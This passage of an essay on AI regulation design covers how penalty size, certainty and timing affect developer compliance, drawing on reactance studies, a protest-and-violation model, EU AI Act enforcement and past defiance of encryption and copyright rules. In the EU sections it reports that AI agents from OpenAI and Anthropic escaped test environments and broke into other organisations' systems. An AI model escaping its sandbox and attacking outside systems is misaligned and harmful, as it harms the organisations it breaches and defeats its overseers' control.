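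Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, found even more control aversion to climate measures. In April 2022 they asked 3,306 Germans how far they agreed with changing their own behaviour if the government strongly recommended it, and if the government enforced it. For a limit of 21°C on living-room heating, 63% agreed when it was voluntary and 25% when it was enforced. On average, enforcement reduced agreement 52% more for the five climate measures than for five Covid ones. The question was about willingness, so many who disagreed might still have obeyed the law while resenting it.

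People who described themselves as altruistic agreed more with the voluntary measures, and enforcement also put them off more. This fits the idea of crowding out, in which enforcement weakens people's own wish to help, because altruistic people have more of that wish to lose. If developers are similar, a regulator that imposes a clumsy mandate could lose the goodwill of the most conscientious among them.

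Some respondents, however, agreed more when a measure was compulsory. Schmelz and Bowles had suspected that these people would do their part only if others had to do theirs. But telling respondents that free-riders would be punished, or presenting a small carbon footprint as a shared moral duty, had almost no effect on agreement. This counts against the idea that a rule's moral message makes compulsion easier to accept, although reading a passage in a questionnaire is a weak test of how people would respond to a law.

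People's beliefs about a measure mattered more. For all five climate measures, the best predictor of control aversion was the feeling that enforcement "restricts my freedom". People who believed a measure worked usually showed less aversion. Enforcing masks and travel limits even raised average agreement among those convinced that these measures were effective, and also among those who did not feel that they restricted their freedom. Belief in effectiveness made no difference for limits on meat and room temperature, perhaps because those limits intrude on people's bodies and homes. Of the climate measures, limits on short flights aroused the least control aversion, possibly because Germans can take a train instead.

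The survey cannot show that believing a measure works makes people less averse to it. As Schmelz and Bowles point out, a keen driver's dislike of car bans may lead him to decide that they don't work. A developer who dislikes mandatory evaluations could likewise persuade himself that they detect nothing. Publishing good evidence that a test works is still worthwhile, but it may not change his mind.

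Schmelz and Bowles do not want governments to give up mandates, and they use a model of electric cars to explain why. Each electric car on the road makes charging stations more profitable and production cheaper, so the next buyer pays less. Banning conventional cars from city centres makes them less useful, but it also weakens drivers' wish to help the climate. If that loss of goodwill is moderate, even a temporary ban can put enough electric cars on the road for sales to keep growing after it ends. If the loss is severe, electric cars may never become common enough for governments to lift the ban. Mandated evaluations might work similarly if testing tools become cheaper as more developers use them.

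### Why certainty can reduce resistance

People may resist a rule more when they think they can still stop it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some read that a law lowering the limits would definitely take effect. Others read that the law would probably take effect but still needed the votes of most officials. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, frequent drivers liked the lower limits more when the law was certain and less when it was only likely. Students who seldom drove hardly reacted either way.

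In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Being able to use a phone while driving became less important to them when the American ban was certain and more important when it was only likely. A ban in India had neither effect, so participants were not simply taking certainty as a sign that the ban was wise. Laurin and colleagues conclude that people rationalise a restriction they cannot escape by persuading themselves that they never much wanted the freedom.

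Certainty does not always reduce resistance, however. The Miami ban was already in force when the women criticised it, although they could still find phosphate detergent in the next county. Schmelz and Bowles report that aversion to Covid measures changed little over four surveys, even though people had lived with the measures for two years. Laurin and colleagues suspect that people would not rationalise a restriction they found abhorrent, such as a law requiring the state to arrange all marriages. Some open-weight developers might find a ban on publishing almost as abhorrent.

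Many AI rules go through a long period when companies lobby for delay and nobody knows whether the rules will survive. These experiments suggest that resistance could grow stronger during this period. A regulator can shorten it by announcing a firm start date and not hinting at further concessions.

### Whether organisations react like people

Most AI safety rules bind companies, and *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* concludes that companies respond less to legal threats than the conventional view predicts. On that view, companies should respond to penalties more rationally than other offenders because they are built to seek profit at the lowest cost and their executives have income and status to lose. This supports the objection that companies calculate and do not feel, so a drafter should set the correct fine and stop worrying about tone.

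In *Battle for Our Souls*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2023) base a theory of corporate deterrence on the psychology of the people inside organisations. Those people care about others, often decide by intuition, and respond to society's condemnation as well as sanctions.

The most direct evidence comes from Australian nursing homes. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, used government inspection results and interviews with the directors of 410 homes. The threat of sanctions improved compliance when the director was not an emotional person but worsened it when the director was. Threats worked no better in profit-making homes than in non-profit ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses are especially calculating. Directors who felt guilt about breaches later ran more compliant homes. Makkai and Braithwaite still thought it would be foolish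 to conclude that regulation can do without sanctions.

Their next study tested the American psychologist Tom Tyler's argument that people obey the law more readily when they think the authorities treat them fairly. Tyler called this fair treatment procedural justice. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) followed 341 homes through two inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart. Inspectors rated each home on 31 standards to show whether compliance had improved. The researchers also asked directors about six aspects of fairness: consistency, accuracy, impartiality, respect for rights, the chance to correct mistakes, and control, which meant having a say and seeing inspectors take notice.

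Only control predicted better compliance. This result supports giving developers a real hearing, but directors answered the questions about control after the second inspection, and those whose homes had improved may have remembered the process more kindly. The lack of an effect for correcting mistakes is weak evidence, because few directors had ever used the appeals process.

Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, found that inspectors' trust in nursing homes was associated with improved compliance, but inspectors may simply have trusted the homes that were already getting better. Developers might also react better to a testing rule if a respected developer explained it instead of a minister. Rosenberg and colleagues report that people react less against a request from someone like themselves than against one from a powerful authority.

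Resentment can do damage even when a company pays its fine. The head of an American nursing-home association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an owner who thought a fine unfair would take the money from food or medical supplies and blame the government. Similarly, an AI company could cut its voluntary safety research to pay for an evaluation it resents, while still complying on paper.

How far this applies to AI depends on the developer. One director's temper can affect a whole nursing home, and the same may be true of a start-up or a small open-weight project. In a frontier company, lawyers and a board help decide whether to comply, so an angry engineer has less influence. But such a company also relies on a few researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire, and if they find a rule insulting, they may put in less effort or leave. Even a purely calculating board would have to take that into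 account. This is an inference from the companies' situation, and nobody has measured the effect.

Giving developers a say in a rule may conflict with making it certain, because people who can still change a rule have a reason to fight it. A regulator can reduce this conflict by inviting objections to an early draft, publishing its replies, and then finalizing the text and the date. Emergency orders, such as the one that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, leave little time for this, but the regulator could promise a hearing soon afterwards.

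### A checklist for a draft

A draft rule might read, "No developer may release a covered model until the agency is satisfied that it is safe." The table shows how the evidence applies to that sentence.

| Check | Problem in the draft | Possible change | Who the evidence is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | It is a prohibition | "A developer must obtain the agency's approval before releasing a covered model" | Mostly British students |
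| Reasons | It names no danger and does not define "safe" | List the dangers, and publish evidence that the tests detect them | The German public |
| Ways to comply | Developers cannot tell which tests will count | Accept several tests, including good ones already in use | Miami householders |
| A hearing | A developer has no chance to answer the agency's doubts | Allow a reply before the decision, and make the agency respond to it in writing | Managers of small nursing homes |
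| Trust | Nobody knows who will decide, or on what grounds | Appoint reviewers whom developers respect, and publish their reasons | The German public |
| Certainty | It has no start date and no time limit | Fix a start date and a deadline for each decision | Students and other members of the public |

Even with all these changes, the agency can still stop a release, and developers who object to that power will notice. If the danger justifies the power, the drafter should keep it, say so plainly and expect some resistance.

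## Setting penalties and timing so that enforcement does not backfire

A drafter who expects some resistance has to decide how large a penalty to set and when to start imposing it. A larger penalty gives every developer a stronger reason to comply, but it may also lead more developers to protest, and protest makes breaking the rule feel more acceptable. If protest has the larger effect, raising the fine increases violations. Nobody has measured this among AI developers. The argument comes from a mathematical model, and the evidence comes from parents, the public and the European Union's first months of enforcement against AI companies.

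### How a higher penalty can increase violations

Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2008), in *Unjust Laws and Illegal Norms*, modelled people who decide separately whether to protest against a law and whether to break it. Applied to AI, the forbidden act might be releasing a model without testing it. The model uses these symbols:

- v is how wrong a developer thinks the act is, which is also the penalty she would consider fair. It varies from one developer to another.
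- S is the expected penalty, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A 3% chance of losing 100 gives an S of 3.
- c is the cost of protesting, such as lost time or a worse relationship with the regulator.
- p is the share of developers who protest.
- λ is how much other people's protest encourages a developer to join in.
- B is the benefit of the forbidden act.
- x is the share of developers who break the rule.
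- δ is the strength of the stigma of breaking it. The stigma fades as violations become common.
- β is how much protest by others makes it easier to break the rule.
- L is the law's expressive power, the extra reluctance people feel because the act is illegal.

A developer protests if

S − v ≥ c − λp

The left side is how excessive she finds the penalty, and the right side is what protesting costs her once she has company. She breaks the rule if

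v ≤ B − S − δ(1 − x) + βp − L

A person breaks the law when the benefit of the act plus the support she draws from other people's protest is at least as great as the sum of the penalty, the stigma, her respect for the law and her own objection to the act.

A higher penalty therefore discourages violations directly and encourages them through protest. To see which effect wins, let f be the share of developers in each one-point band of v, and raise S by one point. A share f of developers now find the penalty excessive enough to protest. Their example brings in a further λf × f, who bring in others, and the total comes to

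dp/dS = f/(1 − λf)

where dp/dS is the extra protest for each extra point of penalty. (This requires λf to be below 1. Otherwise protest would keep growing until it ran out of people.) The extra protest makes violation more attractive by β × dp/dS, while the penalty makes it less attractive by 1. A higher penalty therefore raises violations when

β × dp/dS > 1

In an invented example, v is spread evenly from 0 to 10, so f is 0.1, and the other values are c = 2, λ = 5, B = 6, δ = 2 and L = 1. Then dp/dS is 0.1/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2, and a higher penalty backfires if β is above 5. Raising the penalty S from 3 to 4 raises protest p from 20% to 40%. Violations then rise from 25% to 37.5% if β is 10, but fall from 7.5% to 2.5% if β is 3. When β is 10, a developer whose v is 3 obeys at the lower penalty. She breaks the rule at the higher one because it takes one more point from her, while the extra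 protest is worth two points to her.

The table extends the example to other penalties.

| Expected penalty (S) | Developers who protest | Violations if β = 10 | Violations if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 13 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When β is 10, penalties up to 2 deter violations because nobody thinks they are worth protesting. Between 2 and 7, every increase backfires. Above 7, everyone is already protesting, so raising the penalty deters violations again. A regulator whose penalty is 4 could cut violations to 12.5% either by lowering it to 2 or by tripling it to 12. Carbonara and colleagues favour the lower penalty in cases like this.

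These numbers are illustrative, and the simple example leaves out the sudden jumps that the full model allows. When most people hold moderate opinions, either a low or a high rate of violations can sustain itself, because stigma weakens as more people break the rule. A slightly higher penalty can then move a whole group from the low rate to the high one. Carbonara and colleagues' main real-world example is the American record industry's lawsuits against file-sharers. By their account, downloading soon exceeded its earlier level after the lawsuits.

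The model holds v fixed, so a penalty cannot change anyone's mind about the act. But a heavy fine may convince people that the harm is serious, as Bénabou and Tirole showed, which would reduce both protest and violations. The model also assumes that everyone gains equally from breaking the rule, although an untested release might earn a frontier company a fortune and a hobbyist only some praise. β probably differs among developers too. A hobbyist whose friends all mock a rule may feel free to ignore it, while a company's lawyers would still consider the penalty. A regulator could roughly estimate these quantities with an anonymous survey asking developers what penalty they would consider fair and whether public opposition from their peers would change what they did.

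### When to introduce a penalty

Carbonara and colleagues suggest first passing a law that states a principle without a penalty, then adding the penalty later. In the invented example, half of developers commit the act when no law forbids it. A law without a penalty cuts this to 37.5% through its expressive effect alone, and nobody protests because there is no penalty to object to. When the penalty arrives, fewer people are breaking the rule, so the group is further from the point at which violations sustain themselves. This works only if developers already respect the law to some degree, meaning L is above zero.

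They also recommend small steps, because people react to the size of a change as well as to the penalty itself. Raising a prison term from six months to five years provokes more anger than raising it from four years to five, though the final term is the same. The anger fades as people get used to the new law, but if it was strong enough at first, violations may already have become common enough to continue at that level without it.

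Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim's *Legal Innovation and the Compliance Paradox* (2008), which presents the argument without equations, uses Italy's smoking ban as an example. Italy banned smoking in hospitals and schools, then on trains, and finally in restaurants, after a press campaign about the harms of smoking, and there was little protest. Both the gradual rollout and the campaign may have helped, but the Italian case cannot separate their effects. A regulator could similarly phase in an AI rule by first requiring developers to keep their test results, requiring them to publish a summary a year later, and only then beginning to fine those who do neither.

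A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, may also calm opposition. Carbonara and colleagues cite the USA Patriot Act, the security law passed weeks after the September 2001 attacks. Critics thought it weakened civil liberties, and Congress set it to expire in 2005 but renewed it in March 2006 with no substantial change. Developers who know this history may not find a sunset clause very reassuring. An expiry date also gives opponents something to campaign for, and the speed-limit experiments by Laurin and colleagues suggest that people resist a restriction more when they think they can still escape it. A sunset clause makes most sense when the regulator doesn't know whether the rule will still be useful, as with a required test that new models may soon make obsolete.

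Where gradual change is impossible, Carbonara and colleagues suggest replacing penalties with taxes or rewards, which people are less likely to protest against. A regulator could, for example, promise faster decisions to developers with a good testing record.

Their main warning concerns penalties that a government has announced but cannot yet impose. Such a penalty deters nobody, but people can start protesting against it at once. Suppose a law in the example has no penalty and 37.5% of developers break it. When the legislature announces a penalty of 4, to start later, protest rises to 40%. Until the penalty starts, violations rise towards 52.5% if β is 3, and towards 87.5% if β is 10. They fall again once enforcement begins in the simple example, but they may not in the full model, and that risk grows with the length of the delay.

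The obvious remedy is a shorter delay. Carbonara and colleagues also mention passing a law without notice and enforcing it at once, as Italy did in 2007 with a security measure against immigrants that the government hurried through to defeat protests. For an AI rule, this would do more harm than good, because developers would have no hearing and no time to build the required tests. A regulator could instead consult at length about the duty itself, but leave only a short period between announcing a fine and being able to impose it.

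### The European Union's year without enforcement

The EU delayed enforcement of the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In the meantime, the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

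On Carbonara and colleagues' account, that year could have either reduced defiance or provoked it. The EU put a principle into force before anyone could punish a breach of it, which should have helped. But the Act already stated how large the fines would be, which gave developers an announced penalty to protest against. To follow the advice fully, the EU would have had to leave the fines out of the first law and add them in a second, and legislators may reasonably doubt that they would have the votes to pass the second.

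The companies' conduct does not clearly fit either prediction. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025, before the duties applied, so the gap did not cause its refusal. There is little sign that protest grew afterward. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, and that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Executives who argue for a slowdown are not leading opposition to safety duties, though endorsing a slowdown is easier for a company than accepting a fine.

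There is also no good evidence that the duties had become habits. In the summer of 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. It is still disputed whether either company violated the Act.

These events are too confounded to test the model. No one has counted how many developers neglected their duties during the year, or how many objected to them. The break-ins also gave people a new reason to think that careless testing is wrong, which would reduce protest under any timetable. A regulator who wants to learn from the next gap between duties and enforcement should survey developers on the day the duties start and again just before enforcement begins.

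### Persuasion first, penalties later

Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, who co-wrote the nursing-home studies, proposed a different way to stage enforcement in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They thought a regulator should begin by trying to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning, then imposes fines, and may eventually revoke the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator becomes milder again. They drew these measures as a pyramid with persuasion at the broad base, because persuasion should resolve most cases. They argued that persuasion works better when both sides know that the regulator can impose severe penalties.

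Carbonara and colleagues' stages take effect on set dates and apply to every company at once, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite's depend on each company's conduct. Under responsive regulation, a developer that intends to cooperate can expect never to pay a fine, so its S is close to zero and it has little to protest about. But the severe penalty has to be in law from the start, and Carbonara and colleagues expect that to provoke protest. Legislators can reduce this risk by reserving the severe penalty for companies that have ignored earlier warnings, since other developers are less likely to sympathize with them.

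The EU has so far acted much as Ayres and Braithwaite advise. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, could engage only informally with providers before August 2026. Since then it has had three powers of increasing severity, starting with requests for documents. The Commission left some providers out of its first requests because it had already held close talks with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

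After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

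Under procedural rules in force since 10 August 2026, companies can also see the Commission's file and comment in writing on its preliminary findings, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In the nursing-home study, compliance improved more where managers felt that they had a say and that inspectors took notice. The right to comment gives companies a say, but whether they feel that the Commission takes notice will depend on how it treats their comments.

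The Commission's hardest problem may be the Act's exemption for research. Both companies' agents escaped during testing, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing. If the Commission fines a company for conduct that many developers honestly believed was exempt, it will give them a principled reason to object, and companies that had no objection to the Act may join them. If it drops the matter, companies will take its next informal request less seriously. The Commission can fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. A company fined for refusing to answer would probably get less sympathy than one fined for the incident itself.

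### When a fine is too small

A penalty can also backfire without any protest. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait. The researchers recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres charge 10 shekels (under $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four charged nothing. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine, and the researchers counted late arrivals for another four weeks.

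| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled in the day-care centres that introduced a fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini's preferred explanation is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have excluded their child. The fine led them to believe that the worst penalty was a few shekels, and they still believed this after it was removed. Another explanation is crowding out, in which parents stopped feeling guilty because they now saw the fine as payment for a service. Neither explanation involves defiance, since the parents did not think the fine unjust. The effect is not a general law, because when people imagine a similar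 situation in a questionnaire, a fine tends to make them say they would be more punctual.

A French town got the opposite result with a different kind of fine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late collections in the after-school centres of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town designed the fine with a working group that included parents, and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the town introduced these measures together, the study cannot show which of them mattered. But the possibility of exclusion removed the belief that Gneezy and Rustichini blamed for the failure in Haifa.

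These results suggest that raising fines in small steps is risky. If the first fine is trivial, companies may conclude that breaking the rule is cheap, and a later increase has to overcome that belief. Deschamps and Pénin cite another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which children collected less for charity when they received a small payment than when they received none. With a larger payment, they collected more than with the small one, but still no more than with none. A regulator that wants to start gently may do better to impose a duty with no fine than one with a token fine, as long as it does not imply that penalties cannot follow later.

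Supporters of deterrence can fairly object that much apparent backlash is only a response to weak penalties. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. Suppose an AI company has annual sales of €20 billion, which makes the EU's maximum fine €600 million, and sees only a 5% chance of paying it. The expected penalty is then €30 million. If releasing an untested model a month before a rival is worth €200 million, the company expects to profit from the release, and no theory of norms is needed to explain its choice. A chance this low is plausible because the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

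Other developers' reactions can help a regulator tell a weak penalty from a provocative one. If a company quietly pays its fine and repeats the offence while its peers show no interest, the fine is probably too small. If other developers raise money for the company or start breaking the rule themselves, a moderate increase in the fine may provoke more defiance.

When the fine is too small, the regulator can make it larger or more likely. In the example above, raising the chance from 5% to 50% lifts the expected penalty to €300 million without any change in the law. The two methods are equivalent in Carbonara and colleagues' model, because protest depends only on the expected penalty. Carbonara and colleagues suspect that people may react differently to a large fine than to a likely one, but leave the question open. Hiring more evaluators to make a fine more likely is at least harder to denounce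 as unjust than raising the maximum fine.

The EU's formula could cause trouble among small developers. Because the limit is the higher of the two amounts, a small open-weight developer with sales of €10 million could in principle face a fine larger than its annual sales. The Commission is unlikely to impose one, but the possibility alone would give opponents of the Act a persuasive example. Asnières-sur-Seine avoided this problem by linking the fine to income, and a drafter could do the same by capping fines for small developers at a share of their sales.

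## Earlier technology rules that met open defiance

None of the AI companies described so far has openly broken a binding safety rule and defended doing so. The closest evidence comes from older rules about software and digital files, which some people broke in public and on principle. Many of them were programmers, so their conduct is better evidence about open-weight developers and hobbyists than surveys of the general public are. But the four cases below are a biased sample, because people remember rules that met resistance better than rules that everyone quietly obeyed.

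### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Americans could use it within the country but needed a licence to export it, and the government treated posting it on the internet as an export because foreigners could download it.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years over US export controls on encryption, but prosecutors never charged him. Zimmermann denied exporting the program himself, so he was not clearly defying the controls. Some of his admirers came closer to defiance by wearing T-shirts printed with a few lines of encryption code and a notice that the shirt was a munition. In 1995 MIT Press published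 PGP's source code as a book. This was lawful because the controls did not cover books, and it made the controls look absurd. Officials had already ruled that a cryptography textbook could leave the country but that a floppy disk holding the code printed in it could not.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued the government in 1995.

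Zimmermann defended his actions on privacy grounds. He feared that the government would soon limit encryption at home, and he said that human-rights groups abroad depended on PGP. Bernstein argued that the rules violated free speech, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules made scientists obtain a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. Her last two objections concerned how officials handled applications, and did not depend on whether encryption was dangerous. Clear criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might have met them.

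Hobbyists soon made strong encryption available on servers around the world, but large American firms mostly obeyed the export rules. Netscape, for example, gave foreign customers a version of its web browser with weaker encryption. These firms complained to the government that they were losing sales to foreign rivals.

The government relaxed the rule in stages. In December 1996, President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Department of Commerce, as the Ninth Circuit recounted in an opinion it later withdrew to rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened the rules again before the rehearing. From January 2000, people could post encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it. Bernstein's case ended in 2003, and he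 never won a final ruling on the old rules.

Defiance probably contributed less to this outcome than commercial interests did. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and the software industry had lobbyists to argue for it. PGP's spread did help the lobbyists by making it hard to argue that the controls kept encryption from people abroad.

### Copying music and films

Copyright law has long forbidden people to share copies of songs and films without permission. In 1998 the US Congress also banned distributing tools that break the digital locks on these works.

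People defied the ban on tools more openly. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, helped release DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. Film studios sued *2600*, a hacker magazine that had posted it. When a judge ordered the magazine to take the program down, it linked to hundreds of other copies and called this "electronic civil disobedience". A computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University put together an online gallery of the code in other forms, including a poem and a song. Defenders of DeCSS argued that people should be able to watch DVDs they had bought on a computer running Linux, the free operating system. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that the code was speech but upheld the ban because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen.

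In 2007 the body that licensed the encryption on high-definition discs sent legal notices to websites that had posted one of its keys, a long number. Digg, a news site where users voted for stories, began deleting posts that contained the key. Users reposted it until it filled the front page, and within a day Digg's founder promised to stop deleting it. Most of these users had little to gain because they could do nothing with the key, so their conduct looks more like reactance than most of the cases that follow, although nobody surveyed them about their motives. The licensing body replaced the key, and the ban on tools for breaking such encryption is still law.

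Most people who broke the rules on copying music did not defend themselves in public. They used programs that let strangers copy files from one another's computers. The record industry first sued the companies behind these programs and had the best-known one, Napster, shut down in 2001. Bachmann's *Lesson Spurned?* (2007) describes how Napster's successors protected themselves by avoiding central servers, encrypting data or moving offshore. The Supreme Court ruled against another such company, Grokster, in 2005. By 2007 there were more file-sharing programs than ever, according to the legal scholar Rebecca Giblin, whose work is summarised in Techdirt's *Why The Supreme Court's 'Grokster' Decision Led To More, Not Less*. An unemployed programmer wrote most of one such program, BitTorrent, in his spare time. The lawsuits removed the companies that courts could reach, but people beyond their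 reach continued file sharing.

On 8 September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, began suing individuals. Its first 261 targets included a 12-year-old girl in public housing, who apologised publicly and paid $2,000. The RIAA also offered an amnesty to people who confessed and deleted their music, but only 1,108 signed up. These figures come from EFF (2008), a report on the campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the lawsuits. By 2008 the industry had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people.

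A few defendants fought back, and the penalties they faced became a strong argument against the suits. One court ordered a woman to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, and a jury ordered a student, Joel Tenenbaum, to pay $675,000 for sharing 30. Supporters donated money to Tenenbaum. *Copyright Alert Enforcement* (Depoorter and Van Hiel, 2015) recounts that critics accused the industry of extorting settlements from an unlucky few. Several universities refused to forward the industry's letters to students, which they had no legal duty to do. The University of Central Arkansas went further and ran its network so that nobody could trace a download to a particular student.

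The industry gave up mass lawsuits at the end of 2008. In 2011 it agreed with large internet providers to warn customers instead, and it dropped that scheme too in 2017, though copyright law had barely changed.

### Did downloading rebound within a month?

Carbonara and colleagues use the 2003 lawsuits as their main example of a penalty that backfired. The surviving figures do not support one version of the story, in which downloading was above its earlier level within a month.

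| What was measured | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| US internet users who said they downloaded music | 29% (spring 2003) | 14% (November–December 2003) |
| Volume of file sharing | September 2003 | 14% higher (November 2003) |
| Average users of file-sharing networks worldwide | 3.85 million (August 2003) | 8.87 million (June 2005) |
| US households that downloaded music from these networks | 6.9 million (April 2003) | 7.8 million (March 2007) |

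The percentages of internet users come from telephone surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project. EFF objects that the lawsuits may have made people less willing to admit to downloading, and Pew's researchers accepted that publicity could have affected the answers. But at least some of the fall was real, because comScore, which tracks what people do on their computers, also recorded a significant decline (Mark, 2004, *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads*).

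The 14% rise, which EFF takes from the market researchers NPD, comes closest to showing a quick rebound. It does not show that downloading passed its earlier level, because the RIAA had announced its plan to sue in the summer and downloading may already have dropped by September. If it had fallen by 20%, for example, a 14% rise would have left it 9% below where it began. According to EFF, Pew found more downloading in February 2004 than in late 2003, but put the number of people using file-sharing software at a little over 20 million, whereas about 35 million had said before the lawsuits that they downloaded music. The two questions were not identical, but the gap is too wide to suggest a full recovery even after five months.

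Downloading did eventually grow. Bachmann, using Pew's surveys, finds that file sharing rose steadily from its low point in late 2003 until early 2005. The other two rows of the table come from E-Commerce Times, which quotes figures that EFF favours for users worldwide and that the record industry favours for American households. Both are higher than the level before the lawsuits, though by very different amounts. Neither is proof that the lawsuits caused the growth, since millions of people got faster internet connections in those years. Even EFF's lawyer Fred von Lohmann told Intellectual Property Watch (2008) that he was sure the suits had deterred some people. Most likely, the lawsuits cut downloading sharply for some months and then lost their effect.

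### Experiments on backlash against copyright penalties

In *Copyright Backlash* (2011), the legal scholar Ben Depoorter and his co-authors Van Hiel and Vanneste surveyed 404 students who had downloaded illegally, to test whether harsh penalties can increase copying. Severe sanctions deterred the students a little, but also increased hostility to copyright among frequent downloaders. Students who read about severe sanctions planned to download more than students who read about moderate ones.

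In Depoorter and Van Hiel's later article, the backlash arose once students learned of new technology that made getting caught less likely. The penalties thus seem to have caused both fear and resentment, and the resentment showed in students' plans when the fear was gone. A harsh penalty may therefore reduce copying overall while people still risk getting caught, even though *Copyright Backlash* concludes that tougher sanctions tend to increase it.

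The same article reports a larger version of the experiment, run between 2011 and 2015 with 455 students. Each student read a newspaper story about one way of enforcing copyright and gave an opinion of it. They then imagined new software that cut the chance of detection to one in 100 million, and said what they would do.

| Enforcement in the story | "The policy is unjust" (1 = fully agree, 9 = fully disagree) | "Because of the policy, I will download more" (9 = very much so) | Likely to download in coming years (9 = very likely) |
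|---|---|---|---|
| Damages of $1.5 million for 24 songs | 4.09 | 4.45 | 4.94 |
| Mass lawsuits brought for profit | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.77 |
| The RIAA's lawsuits and settlement letters | 5.47 | 3.88 | 4.91 |
| Warnings from internet providers | 5.74 | 3.84 | 4.39 |

The harshest penalties produced the strongest intentions to download, but the differences are small, about half a point on a nine-point scale. Depoorter and Van Hiel give no significance test alongside them. Every average in the third column is also below the midpoint of 5, so the typical student did not intend to download more out of spite. These were also only stated intentions, from students in a lecture hall who faced no lawsuit.

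The mild warnings barely improved students' opinion of the industry. Depoorter and Van Hiel write that students found the warnings even more unjust than the RIAA's lawsuits, but the scores in the table lean slightly the other way, so students probably disliked both about equally. A warning from their own internet provider may have felt like surveillance, or their opinions may have already hardened. On a scale where 9 meant very immoral, students rated illegal downloading at 4.86 in 2003 and 4.08 in 2014, despite a decade of lawsuits and education. A regulator who starts harshly may not be able to win people back by being gentler later.

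Students who downloaded music and students who did not both thought the chance of getting caught was tiny, so fear of getting caught does not explain the difference between them. Their expectations about other people may have mattered more. On average, students rated the immorality of downloading music at 4.29, but the likelihood that friends would disapprove at only 2.01. The questions differ, so the ratings are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some students had more doubts about downloading than they thought their friends had.

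### Evidence that enforcement reduced copying

Sweden offers the best evidence that enforcement can work, at least for a while. In April 2009 a new law let copyright holders obtain the names of people they suspected of illegal file sharing. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform. Internet traffic was 16% lower over the first six months than the comparison predicted, and music sales were 36% higher. The sales figure is hard to explain unless some people stopped copying music and started buying it.

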